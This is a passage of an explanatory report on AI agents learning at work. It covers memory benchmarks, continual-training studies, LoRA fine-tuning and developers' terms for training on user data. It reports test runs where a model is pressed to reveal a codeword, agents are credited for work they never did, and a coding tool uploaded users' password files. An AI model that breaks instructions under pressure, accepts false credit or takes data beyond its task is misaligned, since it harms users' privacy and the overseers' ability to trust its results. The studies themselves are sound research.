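| Model | Without experience | With experience | First task after a change | Changes correctly recorded after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
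| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9% |

These gains are very large. By the formula above, Gemini 4 Argon closed about 75% of its gap to a perfect score. Comparing that with the 25% from June would not be a fair measure of progress, because Huang and colleagues deliberately limited the agent's actions in each environment so that it could not search everything again on every task. An agent without memory therefore often runs out of actions before it can finish. Comparing the models with each other is fairer, since they all faced the same limits. Experience added 15 points for GPT-5.4, 46 for GPT-5.5 and 52 for GPT-6 Astra.

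The last column is less encouraging, because no model had correctly recorded two fifths of what was new after the first task that a change affected. To separate slow correction from things the agent had never learned, the researchers followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been right before the change. The notes contained 21% of the replacement information after one task and 65% after four. The agents kept about 90% of what was still true, so they were much better at preserving accurate notes than at correcting outdated ones.

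When a change first affected GPT-5.5, it took more steps than usual but tried to update its notes slightly less often. An agent that finds the new folder and finishes the job but leaves the old address in its notes gets full marks for that task, but has to search again on the next one.

Gains also vary widely in other tests that let agents build up skills. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, in order of difficulty. Doing them in sequence generally helped, but much more for some models and in some fields than in others.

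### An exam made of real assignments

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, sets work that is much more like a junior job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 roles in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In one series, the agent does the work of an engineer checking a computer chip. It compares an old design with a new one, diagnoses a faulty counter, patches the old design, reviews its security and writes to customers about faults in chips already sold. Later assignments draw on earlier findings and files, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next.

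The exam tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each harness could keep notes throughout all 120 series. In the first run, agents could submit each assignment once. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could revise once. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 42.2% of the 600 assignments in the first run and 47.7% in the second. It finished 28 of the 120 series in the second run. The median rise between runs across all 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

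It is tempting to read the completion rate as a measure of learning, but an agent that learns nothing could do about as well. Suppose an agent has a steady 75% chance of passing any assignment it reaches. It passes the first assignment in 75% of series, the first two in 56%, and all five in 24%. Since assignments it never reaches count as failures, its completion rate is

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 = 46%.

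Opus 5 completed 48% of assignments and 23% of full series. These completion rates don't show whether it learned on the job, because the assignments also got harder. The average checklist grows from 19 requirements at the first level to 37 at the last, so Opus 5 may well have learned a great deal that the rates don't reflect.

The pass rates at successive levels can't show whether systems improve with experience either, because only series that had gone well so far reached the later assignments. In the run with feedback, the median system passed 55% of the second assignments it reached and 80% of the fifth. The fifth-assignment rates are also based on few series, no more than 14 for half of the systems.

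The rise from feedback measures something different again. The second run gave agents both a hint and another attempt, and some would presumably have passed on a second attempt without the hint. A successful revision also unlocks the next assignment, so one correction can add several passes to the total. Most importantly, correcting rejected work, such as the Harcourt invoice, is different from doing the next piece better.

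The evidence about that second kind of improvement is only suggestive. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 8 full series without feedback and 23 with it, and its pass rate rose more at the last three levels than at the first. Qwen3.8-Max improved on early assignments in both of its harnesses but completed no more of the fourth or fifth assignments. The difference between the two agents could come from what each retained or from how many assignments each revision unlocked.

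The exam did not include a run with memory switched off, which would help to settle this. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating retained knowledge would take a matched run in which the harness returns to its starting state before each series. With the same six models and one chance to revise, Hermes-Agent completed an average of 28.2% of assignments and OpenClaw 16.8%, but harnesses differ in much more than memory, so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

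### Research agents start faster but rarely finish better

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of an AI agent working through series of three to five related machine-learning projects. One copy kept its conversation, files and results from project to project, while another started each project with an empty workspace. The projects were small, such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits noisy data, and each had a 30-minute limit.

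To measure speed and quality together, the researchers tracked the best solution each agent had found at every moment and averaged its score over the time available:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score so far) dt

*B* is the time limit, and the score is zero until the agent produces a valid solution. Suppose *B* is 30 minutes, and each copy's first valid solution scores 0.8 and is never improved. The experienced copy finds its solution after 10 minutes and the other after 19. Their values of *U* are 0.8 × 20/30 = 0.53 and 0.8 × 11/30 = 0.29. On a 100-point scale, experience raises *U* by 24 points, although the final solutions are equally good.

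Experience raised *U* for all five agents. Kimi K3 gained 21.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9, while the gains were much smaller for GPT-5.4 (3.0), GPT-5.6-Sol (6.1) and Claude Opus 5 (7.5). The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Only Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final solutions, by 7.6 points, while the other four agents changed by less than one point in either direction.

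Most of the benefit came from a quicker start. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience than without it, and Sonnet 4.6 was 8.6 minutes sooner. When Qin and colleagues discounted both the time to the first solution and its quality, no agent had any advantage left. The experienced agents had better openings but were no better at improving a solution once they had one. An employer might still be pleased with that, since a worker who does equally good work in less time is worth more. (Apart from GPT-5.6-Sol, which they ran three times, the figures come from one pair of runs per series, so small differences mean little.)

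The researchers also checked whether the content of the lessons mattered. In a series of projects on energy forecasting, they started every project in a fresh session. Some agents got short cards with findings from earlier work in the same series, some got cards from an unrelated series, and some got none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final results about as much as the relevant ones.

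This is a problem for any test that only turns memory on and off, including *Continual Learning Bench*. Such a test can't show whether notes help because they contain something the agent needed to know about the job, or because any notes from a previous project remind it to check its work. Relevant cards did improve the first solution for three of the four agents tested, so their content had some effect. But cards sometimes did harm, as when very specific ones kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker type of forecasting model than it might otherwise have chosen.

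*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness. Researchers often don't know what one task in a series could teach an agent about the next. Even a perfect memory is useless if the tasks have nothing in common, and when they are nearly identical, an agent can score well by copying its last answer. *AgentCL* criticises earlier benchmarks for stringing tasks together with little analysis of how they relate. Its own series, in coding, research and language reasoning, control those relations so that a tester can check whether an agent combines lessons from several earlier tasks.

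### Sessions that never end

A firm could leave one session running instead of saving notes between sessions. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) tests this with a method that removes selected parts of the history to keep the context within 80,000 tokens. On each of four benchmarks, it compares an agent that does all the tasks one after another in a single session with an agent that gets a fresh session for each task, to find out whether performance holds up as the session grows. The method would succeed even if the two agents performed equally well, but that result would only show that the agent in the long session hadn't got worse, not that it had learned from earlier tasks.

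In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents working through a long data analysis took fewer steps per request as they went on and relied more on data and code they had prepared earlier. Resetting an agent's programming environment once, partway through, helped in analyses where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. This makes sense because a reset discards good preparation along with bad.

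The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the researchers used the same questions to identify which analyses were going badly and to test whether a reset helped. They identified those analyses by their accuracy without a reset, and an agent that was merely unlucky on those questions would tend to do better on another try, with or without a reset. Somebody deciding when to restart a real assistant would also need to recognise a bad state before seeing the results.

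Improvements to the agent can fail to accumulate for similar reasons. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied repeated attempts to optimise an agent for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Gains accumulated only when the process included checks that new changes had not damaged earlier abilities. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues' code-repair agent applied each new lesson everywhere, it did worse than an agent with no learning.

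### Do better models learn more on the job?

In Anthropic's test with the game Slay the Spire, a file of notes helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that agents do get better with experience. The comparison is useful because it measures how much memory helped each model, not just which model played better. But Anthropic published only the ratio, so the improvements could have been 30% and 10% or 3% and 1%, a difference that would matter a lot to a firm. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 reached the game's final act three times as often, but this is partly because it is the stronger player.

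Huang and colleagues also found that the gains from experience rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. In the research projects, however, stronger models tended to benefit less. Experience raised the scores of Sonnet 4.6's final solutions by 7.6 points but lowered those of the more capable Opus 5 by 0.9. Qin and colleagues suggest that experience adds less for a stronger model because it already finds a good solution from a fresh start.

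The kind of knowledge involved may explain the disagreement. A capable model can work out a sensible forecasting method in half an hour, so remembering last week's method saves little time. But even a very capable model can't deduce which seats a particular cinema sells at a discount, or that Harcourt refunds 5%. If this is right, notes about general technique will matter less as models improve, while notes about the firm's own arrangements will remain useful, and better models will make better use of them.

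### Evidence from real workplaces

All of these results come from simulations, benchmarks and a card game. None of the studies followed an agent through weeks of work for a real employer. *MetaClaw* (2026) covers 44 workdays and lets the rules change through user feedback, but the workdays are simulated. Sellers' testimonials come from real work, but they don't compare the agent with the same agent without its memory.

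A before-and-after study in an office would be hard to interpret. Over six months, the developer may replace the model, clerks may get better at giving instructions, and staff may begin passing difficult invoices to somebody else. Any of these could raise the assistant's score even if its notes didn't help.

A firm could avoid most of these problems by using the method from the start of the section. Each month, the builders' merchant could run 50 recent invoices through two copies of the assistant, one with its notes and one without. Both copies would need to work offline, so that neither could post anything or look up how a clerk had booked the invoice. A clerk would mark both sets without knowing which copy had produced them. If the copy with notes got 47 right and the other got 41, the normalised gain would be (47 − 41) / (50 − 41) = 67%. Giving a third copy the notes from an unrelated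 department would help show whether the gain came from the lessons about suppliers or from the assistant being more careful when it has something to read.

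## Can a model's weights be updated for one workplace while it works there?

Saved notes don't change a model's weights, but a firm could have the weights trained on its own work, perhaps every night, so that its accounts assistant runs on a slightly different model each day. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* treats this as a possible final stage for AI remote workers. Researchers have built small versions that work in simulations, and at least one company retrains models for its customers every week. The main difficulty is telling which of the model's attempts it should be trained on.

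### Training a private set of weights

Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on the customer's own examples and can change every weight, so each customer needs a separate copy of the whole model. If the model has 8 billion weights stored in two bytes each, one copy takes up 16 gigabytes, and copies for a hundred customers take up 1.6 terabytes.

Developers call LoRA's small added set of weights, Δ, an adapter. As *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains, the adapter consists of two small matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying them gives the change to the model:

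Δ = B × A

Suppose one part of the model is a table of 16 million weights, with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. *B* could have 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* could have 8 rows and 4,000 columns. Together they hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original, but their product is the same size as the original table, so the computer can add the two. The 8 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory.

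SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that models trained with LoRA often produce worse output than fully fine-tuned ones. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a LoRA training service called Tinker, says its version can match full fine-tuning.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

The weights that store a lesson about Harcourt Tiles, and so produce "£950", also help the assistant with VAT, dates and polite emails. Training on Harcourt invoices adjusts those weights to reduce errors on Harcourt invoices, without checking whether errors on VAT are growing. This is how catastrophic forgetting happens, and it can happen with an adapter too. The firm can always detach the adapter to get the original model back, but older abilities can get worse while it is attached.

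One remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier work with the new ones so that training penalizes errors on both. A customer rarely has the developer's original training data, but it can keep records of its own past work. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) also mention research in which the model generates substitutes for the old examples.

Other methods limit how far the weights can move. One adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

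total error = error on new work + λ × Σ importanceᵢ × (change in weight *i*)²

A weight that mattered a lot for earlier tasks has high importance, so changing it is penalized more. λ sets how strongly training protects old abilities relative to learning new ones, and if it is too high, the model hardly learns at all. LoRA also limits change because it adjusts so few numbers. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) cites earlier research that found LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less.

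Developers can also put new knowledge in a separate part of the model, either by freezing each finished adapter and starting another or by attaching a memory module. In Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, a small module updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. With several adapters, though, the system has to choose the right one for each task. Cheng and colleagues' code-repair agent did worse with the wrong written skill than with none, and the wrong adapter could presumably do similar harm.

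### MetaClaw: rules at once, training during meetings

*MetaClaw* combines written rules with private training for an agent that edits files and runs commands on someone's computer. After the agent fails a task, a language model reads the record and writes a short rule, such as "make a backup before changing a file". The rule goes into the agent's instructions immediately.

Training takes minutes to hours, and loading the new weights briefly interrupts the agent, so MetaClaw waits until the user is away. It trains during the sleeping hours the user has set, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar. A separate model scores the agent's saved attempts, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust a LoRA adapter. If the user returns early, training pauses until the user is away again.

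When its rules change, MetaClaw removes earlier attempts from the training data. Suppose the accounts assistant enters Harcourt's invoice at £1,000 and gets a low score, and the system then writes a rule about the 5% refund. With that rule in its instructions, the assistant gets the invoice right. If the old record stayed in the training data, training would penalise the weights for a mistake the rule had already fixed, and could push them away from behaviour that works well with the rule.

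The trainer throws out everything it collected under the old rules, including successes, so a workplace that produces a new rule every few days might rarely build up enough records to train on. The rule library also never removes rules. When Harcourt's refund falls to 4%, the old rule stays next to the new one.

The researchers tested MetaClaw on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, split into a 30-day part and an easier 14-day part. Some questions were multiple choice. In others the agent had to produce a file, and the task counted as complete only if the file passed every automatic check. The table shows the results for Kimi-K2.5, the only model they both trained and gave rules to.

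| Kimi-K2.5 with | Accuracy, 30 days | Files completed, 30 days | Accuracy, 14 days | Files completed, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Written rules and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

In the 30-day part, rules improved the agent's answers but did not help it finish more files. In one task, the agent had to add a four-field entry to a log. The rules specified how to write the time, but the agent still left out the list of changes. After training, it filled in all four fields. Training also slightly lowered the model's multiple-choice accuracy as it got better at handling files.

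The researchers did not test training without rules, so the results show only what training added to the rules. The gains also disappeared towards the end of the 30 days, when the tasks were hardest and every version did about equally badly.

### Training while the work goes on

Fallah and colleagues' system, continual learning as a service (CLaaS), updates a model while it is in use. One GPU (the kind of processor that runs and trains models) handles requests while another trains a LoRA adapter on recent work. The system loads each new version of the adapter into the running model. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a test conversation takes 30 to 60, so training does not delay the work.

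Reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at the same request, but an agent at work can't post an invoice eight different ways. CLaaS therefore uses methods that need only one attempt, and it reuses each record for several updates. With one of these methods, the final success rate was 31.2% when the system kept each record for one update and 43.9% when it kept records for 25. Training collapsed when it kept them for 50, because the old records no longer matched the current model's behavior.

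The test job was to follow rules under attack. The small open model Qwen3-8B received instructions, such as never to reveal a codeword, and another model had up to three tries at talking it into breaking them. A short program checked each answer. There were 100 scenarios, in five groups of 20, and the researchers tested the model on all five groups after it had trained on each one. If *M*ⱼₖ is the success rate on group *k* after training on group *j*, then

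final score = (M₅₁ + M₅₂ + M₅₃ + M₅₄ + M₅₅) / 5

Forgetting is the average drop, over the first four groups, from the model's best score on a group to its score at the end.

Without any learning, the model resisted 27.2% of attacks. When the harness put feedback from earlier attacks into its context, the final score was 24.1%, with 8.9 points of forgetting. The best training method reached 75.2%, with 4.2 points of forgetting. It gives the checker's feedback to a slowly changing copy of the model, then moves the working model's probabilities towards the copy's.

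The 75.2% includes scenarios that the model had already trained on. Its average on groups of scenarios it had not yet trained on is a better guide to new work: 61.2%, against 28.3% for the version with feedback in its context. The in-context version was also a weak baseline. It received up to 20,000 tokens of raw records of past attacks, with the oldest dropped when space ran out, and did slightly worse than with no feedback. The comparison therefore doesn't show how training would compare with a well-kept playbook.

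### When nightly training makes a model worse

In CLaaS, a program checked whether each answer broke a rule. In November 2026, Kongsilp tested what happens when a model has to learn from less reliable judgements. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. In the main test, the smaller model handled 30 requests a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, the system trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts a judge accepted. Regular exams on 50 unseen shopping tasks, scored out of 100, measured the model's progress.

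Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated working lives, most for 14 days and some for as long as a year. The table compares the judges. The last two rows come from later experiments with a more realistic simulated user, in which training on true outcomes still reached 62 or 63.

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | Little change |
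| The true outcome | 63 | One separate run still scored 61 after a year |
| The model itself | 27 | It had reached 55 by day 7 |
| The model, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 | Separate year-long runs ended at 5 |
| A reader of users' reactions, second version | 23 | Two runs succeeded and three collapsed |
| A reader of users' reactions, third version | 45 | It fell to 15 by day 60 |

The self-judging model improved quickly for a week and then lost most of its gains. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs to stop the decline, including one that froze the older adapters, but the scores for all four had fallen to between 26 and 38 by day 14. The usual methods for preventing forgetting can't do much if what the model is newly learning is wrong.

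Kongsilp built a separate scoring model that read only the user's request and reaction, so that the agent would not grade its own work. The second version of the scoring model scored politeness as approval. In one case, the agent bought nothing and the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving, yet the scoring model gave the attempt top marks. Three of the five runs trained on polite farewells like this on the first night. Their exam scores dropped to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

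The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but the fifth learned from a single polite give-up on the first night and fell to 0.

Across 97 of the 14-day runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader of reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those finished with scores between 0 and 3. Twelve of the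 other thirteen finished at 28 or higher.

Keeping failures out did not protect the gains for long. The four good runs with the third version had faded to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. Those runs received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for a model that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know why they faded. Giving a model two lessons a day chosen by true outcome would help show whether having too few lessons was the cause.

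A second test put the models in customer service, where simulated customers could not see the database the agent was supposed to change and often sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done. The reader understood the customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures, and the larger model's success rate on exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Even when the model learned from true outcomes, its success rate fell to 13%. About three quarters of those correct lessons concerned airlines. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score in telecoms, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%.

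These models are very small, and in the shop they learned little more than to complete a purchase. The model bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Subtler skills might improve or decay differently.

Kongsilp's results are consistent with those of Fallah and colleagues. The models kept their gains when training relied on checked outcomes and a steady supply of successes, and lost them when failures were counted as successes or good training examples became scarce. An accounts office would probably have both problems. For example, a clerk who thanks the model for processing forty invoices has seldom checked them all, so training on that feedback could count errors as successes.

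### What a real firm would run into

Many workplace lessons come with very few examples. Harcourt might send three invoices a month. One correction is enough to write a note, but *MetaClaw* waits for a larger batch before training because too few attempts make the weights change erratically, and CLaaS waits until it has 32 stored examples. The merchant could reach that number sooner by pooling invoices from all its suppliers, but training would then mostly teach general bookkeeping habits and might not teach Harcourt's 5%.

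Somebody also has to score the work, since contracts and accounts lack the automatic tests that code has. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, first built its own benchmark of law-firm tasks. The speaker in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* says a company can't train models without a good benchmark. ZenML (2026) reports that the training company Trajectory used Harvey's benchmark to train an open Nvidia model in under 24 hours. The share of unseen legal tasks that the model passed in full rose from 0% to 5.8%.

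Later events can sometimes supply a score. Datawizz (2026), which sells a retraining service, suggests counting a reopened support ticket as a failure. The merchant could do the same with entries its accountant reverses at the end of the month, although by then the assistant might have repeated the mistake for weeks.

Some corrections will be wrong, and a few may be malicious. Private weights at least confine the damage to one firm. Fallah and colleagues' model still improved when trained on hostile messages, because the attacker couldn't control the score. But if the clerk's reaction is the score, a clerk who misremembers Harcourt's refund as 15% trains the assistant to make the same error. Using a larger model to interpret reactions may not solve this, because the 32-billion-weight model used to train Kongsilp's reader misclassified about half of the politely unhappy messages as approval.

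Serving many versions of a model takes less space with adapters than with full copies. If each adapter is 0.4% of an 8-billion-weight model, a hundred adapters take up 6.4 gigabytes, compared with 1.6 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Frequent updates create a separate problem for the many services that speed up answers with a small "draft" model, which guesses the next few tokens for the main model to check all at once. Baseten, a company that runs models for others, warns that the guesses get worse as the main model changes, so every new version needs its own draft model.

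Each version also needs testing, since an adapter that fixes rebates may break credit notes. RELAI (2026), which sells software for improving agents, warns that fixes often cause regressions that nobody notices. A small test won't reliably catch them. Suppose the assistant books 90% of invoices correctly and the firm tests each version on 50 of them. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.083,

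or about 8 percentage points either way, so the firm could easily miss a drop from 90% to 85%. With nightly updates, it would need a much larger test every night.

Removing a lesson is harder still. When Harcourt changes its refund, or objects to having its terms in a model, somebody can delete a note, but an adapter has no line to delete. The firm can train the new figure over the old one, which may not work, discard the adapter and everything else it has learned, or go back to the version saved before the lesson and repeat all the later training without it. One night's training in Kongsilp's shop took about two minutes, so repeating 90 nights would take about three hours, but a larger model would need much longer. The firm would also have to remove the record from its replay data, or the next night's training would teach the lesson again.

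### Who offers this now

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Tessl, a software company, notes that OpenAI told businesses in 2025 that fine-tuning was like having a suit tailored. Google's LoRA tuning for Gemini was available in January 2026, according to Transformer.

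Much of the newer business uses open models, whose weights customers can download. Tinker, a training service, has been generally available since December 2025. Customers write a training program as if it would run on a single machine, and Tinker runs it across many GPUs. A large firm can also train its own model, as Thomson Reuters has done, with safeguards meant to preserve the model's earlier abilities.

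Among these suppliers, Trajectory comes closest to continuous training. It retrains open models on records of how people use its customers' products, including their edits and repeated requests. MediaPost reports that Trajectory does this weekly, and that updating every hour or after every interaction is still a goal. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, customers choose which records to train on, and each new version must pass their tests and approval process before release. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* relays a November report that Trajectory is opening its platform to the public.

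One of Trajectory's first customers was Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants for other companies. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) describes how Trajectory retrains Decagon's system on cases that the AI had to hand to a person. Those cases presumably come from many companies' support desks, so the retrained model may not be exclusive to any one workplace. Some coding tools go further and retrain on corrections from all their users.

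The names of these products can mislead buyers. Datawizz calls its service Continuous Learning but describes it as "configurable, not always-on". RELAI also sells "continual learning", but the fixes it lists are changes to prompts, tools, memory, workflows, code and the choice of model, so a firm's agent could improve without anyone training a model's weights.

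## Which workplace data may developers train on, and what do they disclose?

A firm that pays for private training knows its records are going into a model. Most firms never buy this service, but a developer may still train its next general model on some of what their staff type. Whether it could train on the clerk's remark about Harcourt Tiles depends mainly on which kind of account the clerk used on Monday.

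Developers offer access to the same models in three ways. Individuals open free or paid consumer accounts. Employers buy and manage business accounts for their staff. A firm's own software, including the harness around an AI worker, can send requests directly to the model through a programming interface, or API.

### What the terms allow

| Developer | Consumer account | Business account | Programming interface |
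|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training allowed unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in (2025 terms) | No training unless the customer opts in (since March 2023) |
| Anthropic | Training allowed unless the user opts out | No training by default | No training by default |
| Google | Training allowed unless the user turns off Gemini Apps Activity | No training outside the customer's domain without permission | Training allowed on free use but not on paid use (2025 terms) |
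| Microsoft, including GitHub | Training allowed on GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless the user opts out | No training on Copilot Business or Enterprise | No training on Azure customers' prompts without permission (2025 terms) |
| Cursor | Training allowed only if the user agrees, which includes turning off Privacy Mode | No training without explicit agreement | No training without explicit agreement |

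Except for the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, these developers may train on an individual's data unless that person opts out, but on a company's data only if the company opts in. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, refers to "individuals using products such as ChatGPT, and Codex". Gupta's catalogue entry *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists no training by default for Anthropic's API.

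In 2025 Anthropic loosened its terms for consumer accounts so that it trains on conversations with Claude unless the user opts out, according to Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*. Anthropic's own notice instead lists conversations that the user "has opted into" sharing. Both descriptions can fit a user who accepted the new terms and left the setting alone, but Stanford's is more useful to someone who can't remember making a choice, because it states what happens by default.

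The Stanford article also describes a study by Jennifer King and colleagues, who compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They read 28 documents, including sub-policies and help pages linked from the main policies, to find out whether each company trains on chats, what personal data it collects for training, and how users can opt in or out. All six companies train on chats by default. Some let users opt out and others don't, some keep the data indefinitely, and some let people read the transcripts. King's team recommends that developers ask for permission first. Because the study covers only policies, it shows what companies have reserved the right to do with consumers' chats, but not which chats were used for training.

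Anthropic has a separate permission to train on feedback, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026). When a user clicks a thumbs button or reports a bug, that permission covers chats and coding sessions, within the limits of Anthropic's contracts. A clerk who gives the Harcourt entry a thumbs-down might therefore submit the 5% along with the complaint, even with the training setting off. Google's notice for its consumer Gemini apps also covers feedback, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas quotes a passage from the notice in which Google asks users not to enter confidential information.

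Google promises customers of Workspace, its office software, that it won't train generative models on their content "outside your domain without permission". This wording seems to allow Google to train a model that serves only that customer.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is more specific than most about what it collects. Since 24 April 2026, it has trained by default on individuals' use of its Copilot assistant. The data can include prompts, the suggestions a user accepts or edits, the code around the cursor, file names, ratings and how a user moves around a project. GitHub shares this data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. It does not train on code that is only stored in a private repository, but when an individual works on that code with Copilot, the code becomes part of the interaction, and GitHub may train on it unless the user has opted out.

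Cursor's terms of September 2026, which ConductAtlas reproduces, rule out training unless the user has explicitly agreed. According to an earlier Cursor page, recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and actions in the editor when a user turns off Privacy Mode. Cursor has said that more than half of its users have Privacy Mode on, according to a quote in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

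Terms can also differ within one product. The same thread quotes another coding tool's statement that its model suppliers did not train on users' data, except in the case of Grok Code Fast 1 during its free period. When some Cursor subscriptions began to include an assistant called Grok Bot, yu-iskw asked in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account* whether it had anything like Privacy Mode, because it appeared to follow xAI's terms instead of Cursor's. An employer who has checked a tool's terms may need to check again when the tool adds a new model.

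### Storing data without training on it

A developer can keep a firm's records without having permission to train on them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days when customers use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Its safety systems need that history to detect some kinds of misuse that show up only across many requests. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that several enterprise customers had agreements that Anthropic would keep nothing. Those customers lost that protection, but Anthropic's ordinary terms still determine whether it may train on the data it stores.

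A tool can also upload far more than its task needs. Axios reports a test in which Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceX's AI division, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes. Willison (2026) quotes a user who ran it in a home directory and saw it upload a password database, documents and photos. The company responded that the early beta had retained data by default, except for customers with a no-retention agreement, and that it had respected the choice of anyone who disabled uploads. It turned retention off by default and announced that it had deleted everything, though Axios could not establish how customers might verify this. Neither account shows that the company trained on the files. (SpaceX has since given the name Grok Build to Cursor, which it bought, so the two products are easy to confuse.)

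### Does office work reach the next model?

AI systems presumably do the work most like a junior employee's, such as posting invoices for months under a clerk's supervision, mostly through business accounts or an API. By default, developers therefore exclude from training many of the records that would be most useful for building a better accounts assistant, while they may train on a student's questions about an essay.

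Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose people use an AI system for 1,000 bookkeeping sessions, 800 on business accounts and 200 on personal ones. If 1% of the business sessions belong to firms that opt in, and 60% of the personal sessions belong to people who leave training on, the developer may train on

(800 × 0.01) + (200 × 0.60) = 8 + 120 = 128 sessions.

Personal accounts supplied a fifth of the work but 94% of the usable records. Those records probably overrepresent freelancers and very small firms, whose bookkeeping differs from that of a builders' merchant.

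Business customers who opt in could change this quickly. One large company that shared a million sessions would supply more data than a great many freelancers combined, and a developer might offer such a company favorable terms. But none of the public disclosures described below states how many firms have opted in or how much work they have shared, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1% is too low.

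Workplace data can also reach training through employees' personal accounts. The employer's business terms don't cover those accounts, and the developer may be unable to tell that a chat about invoices came from someone's job. GitHub partly addresses this by excluding repositories that belong to enterprises. Some employers also set their own restrictions. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained prior written approval. Personal accounts are also more likely to supply isolated tasks than long-running work. A clerk might paste one puzzling invoice into a personal chatbot, but is much less likely to connect the chatbot to the firm's accounting system and supervise it for six months.

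Even when developers may train on workplace data, they may filter out the part that matters most for agents. Microsoft trained its coding model MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on prompts from individuals' Copilot accounts but first removed records of tool use, according to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026). Those records would have shown which files an agent opened, which commands it ran and what the commands returned. The filter presumably protects users' secrets, but it also removes the evidence of how an agent went wrong.

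Developers have other ways to get examples of work. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work". Anthropic may include data from its employees' use of unreleased models, and Microsoft has trained on its own employees' use of Copilot. So the next model may be trained on plenty of office work but little of what ordinary customers do. An accountant whom OpenAI pays to write a task can also supply the right answer, which a log from the builders' merchant might lack. But the accountant is less likely to include the unwritten knowledge that staff at a firm share, such as which supplier gives a 5% refund.

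Programming is a partial exception. AI developers can collect coding work much more easily than bookkeeping, because individuals run coding agents on personal accounts and the developers' own staff write a lot of software.

### What developers told the European Union

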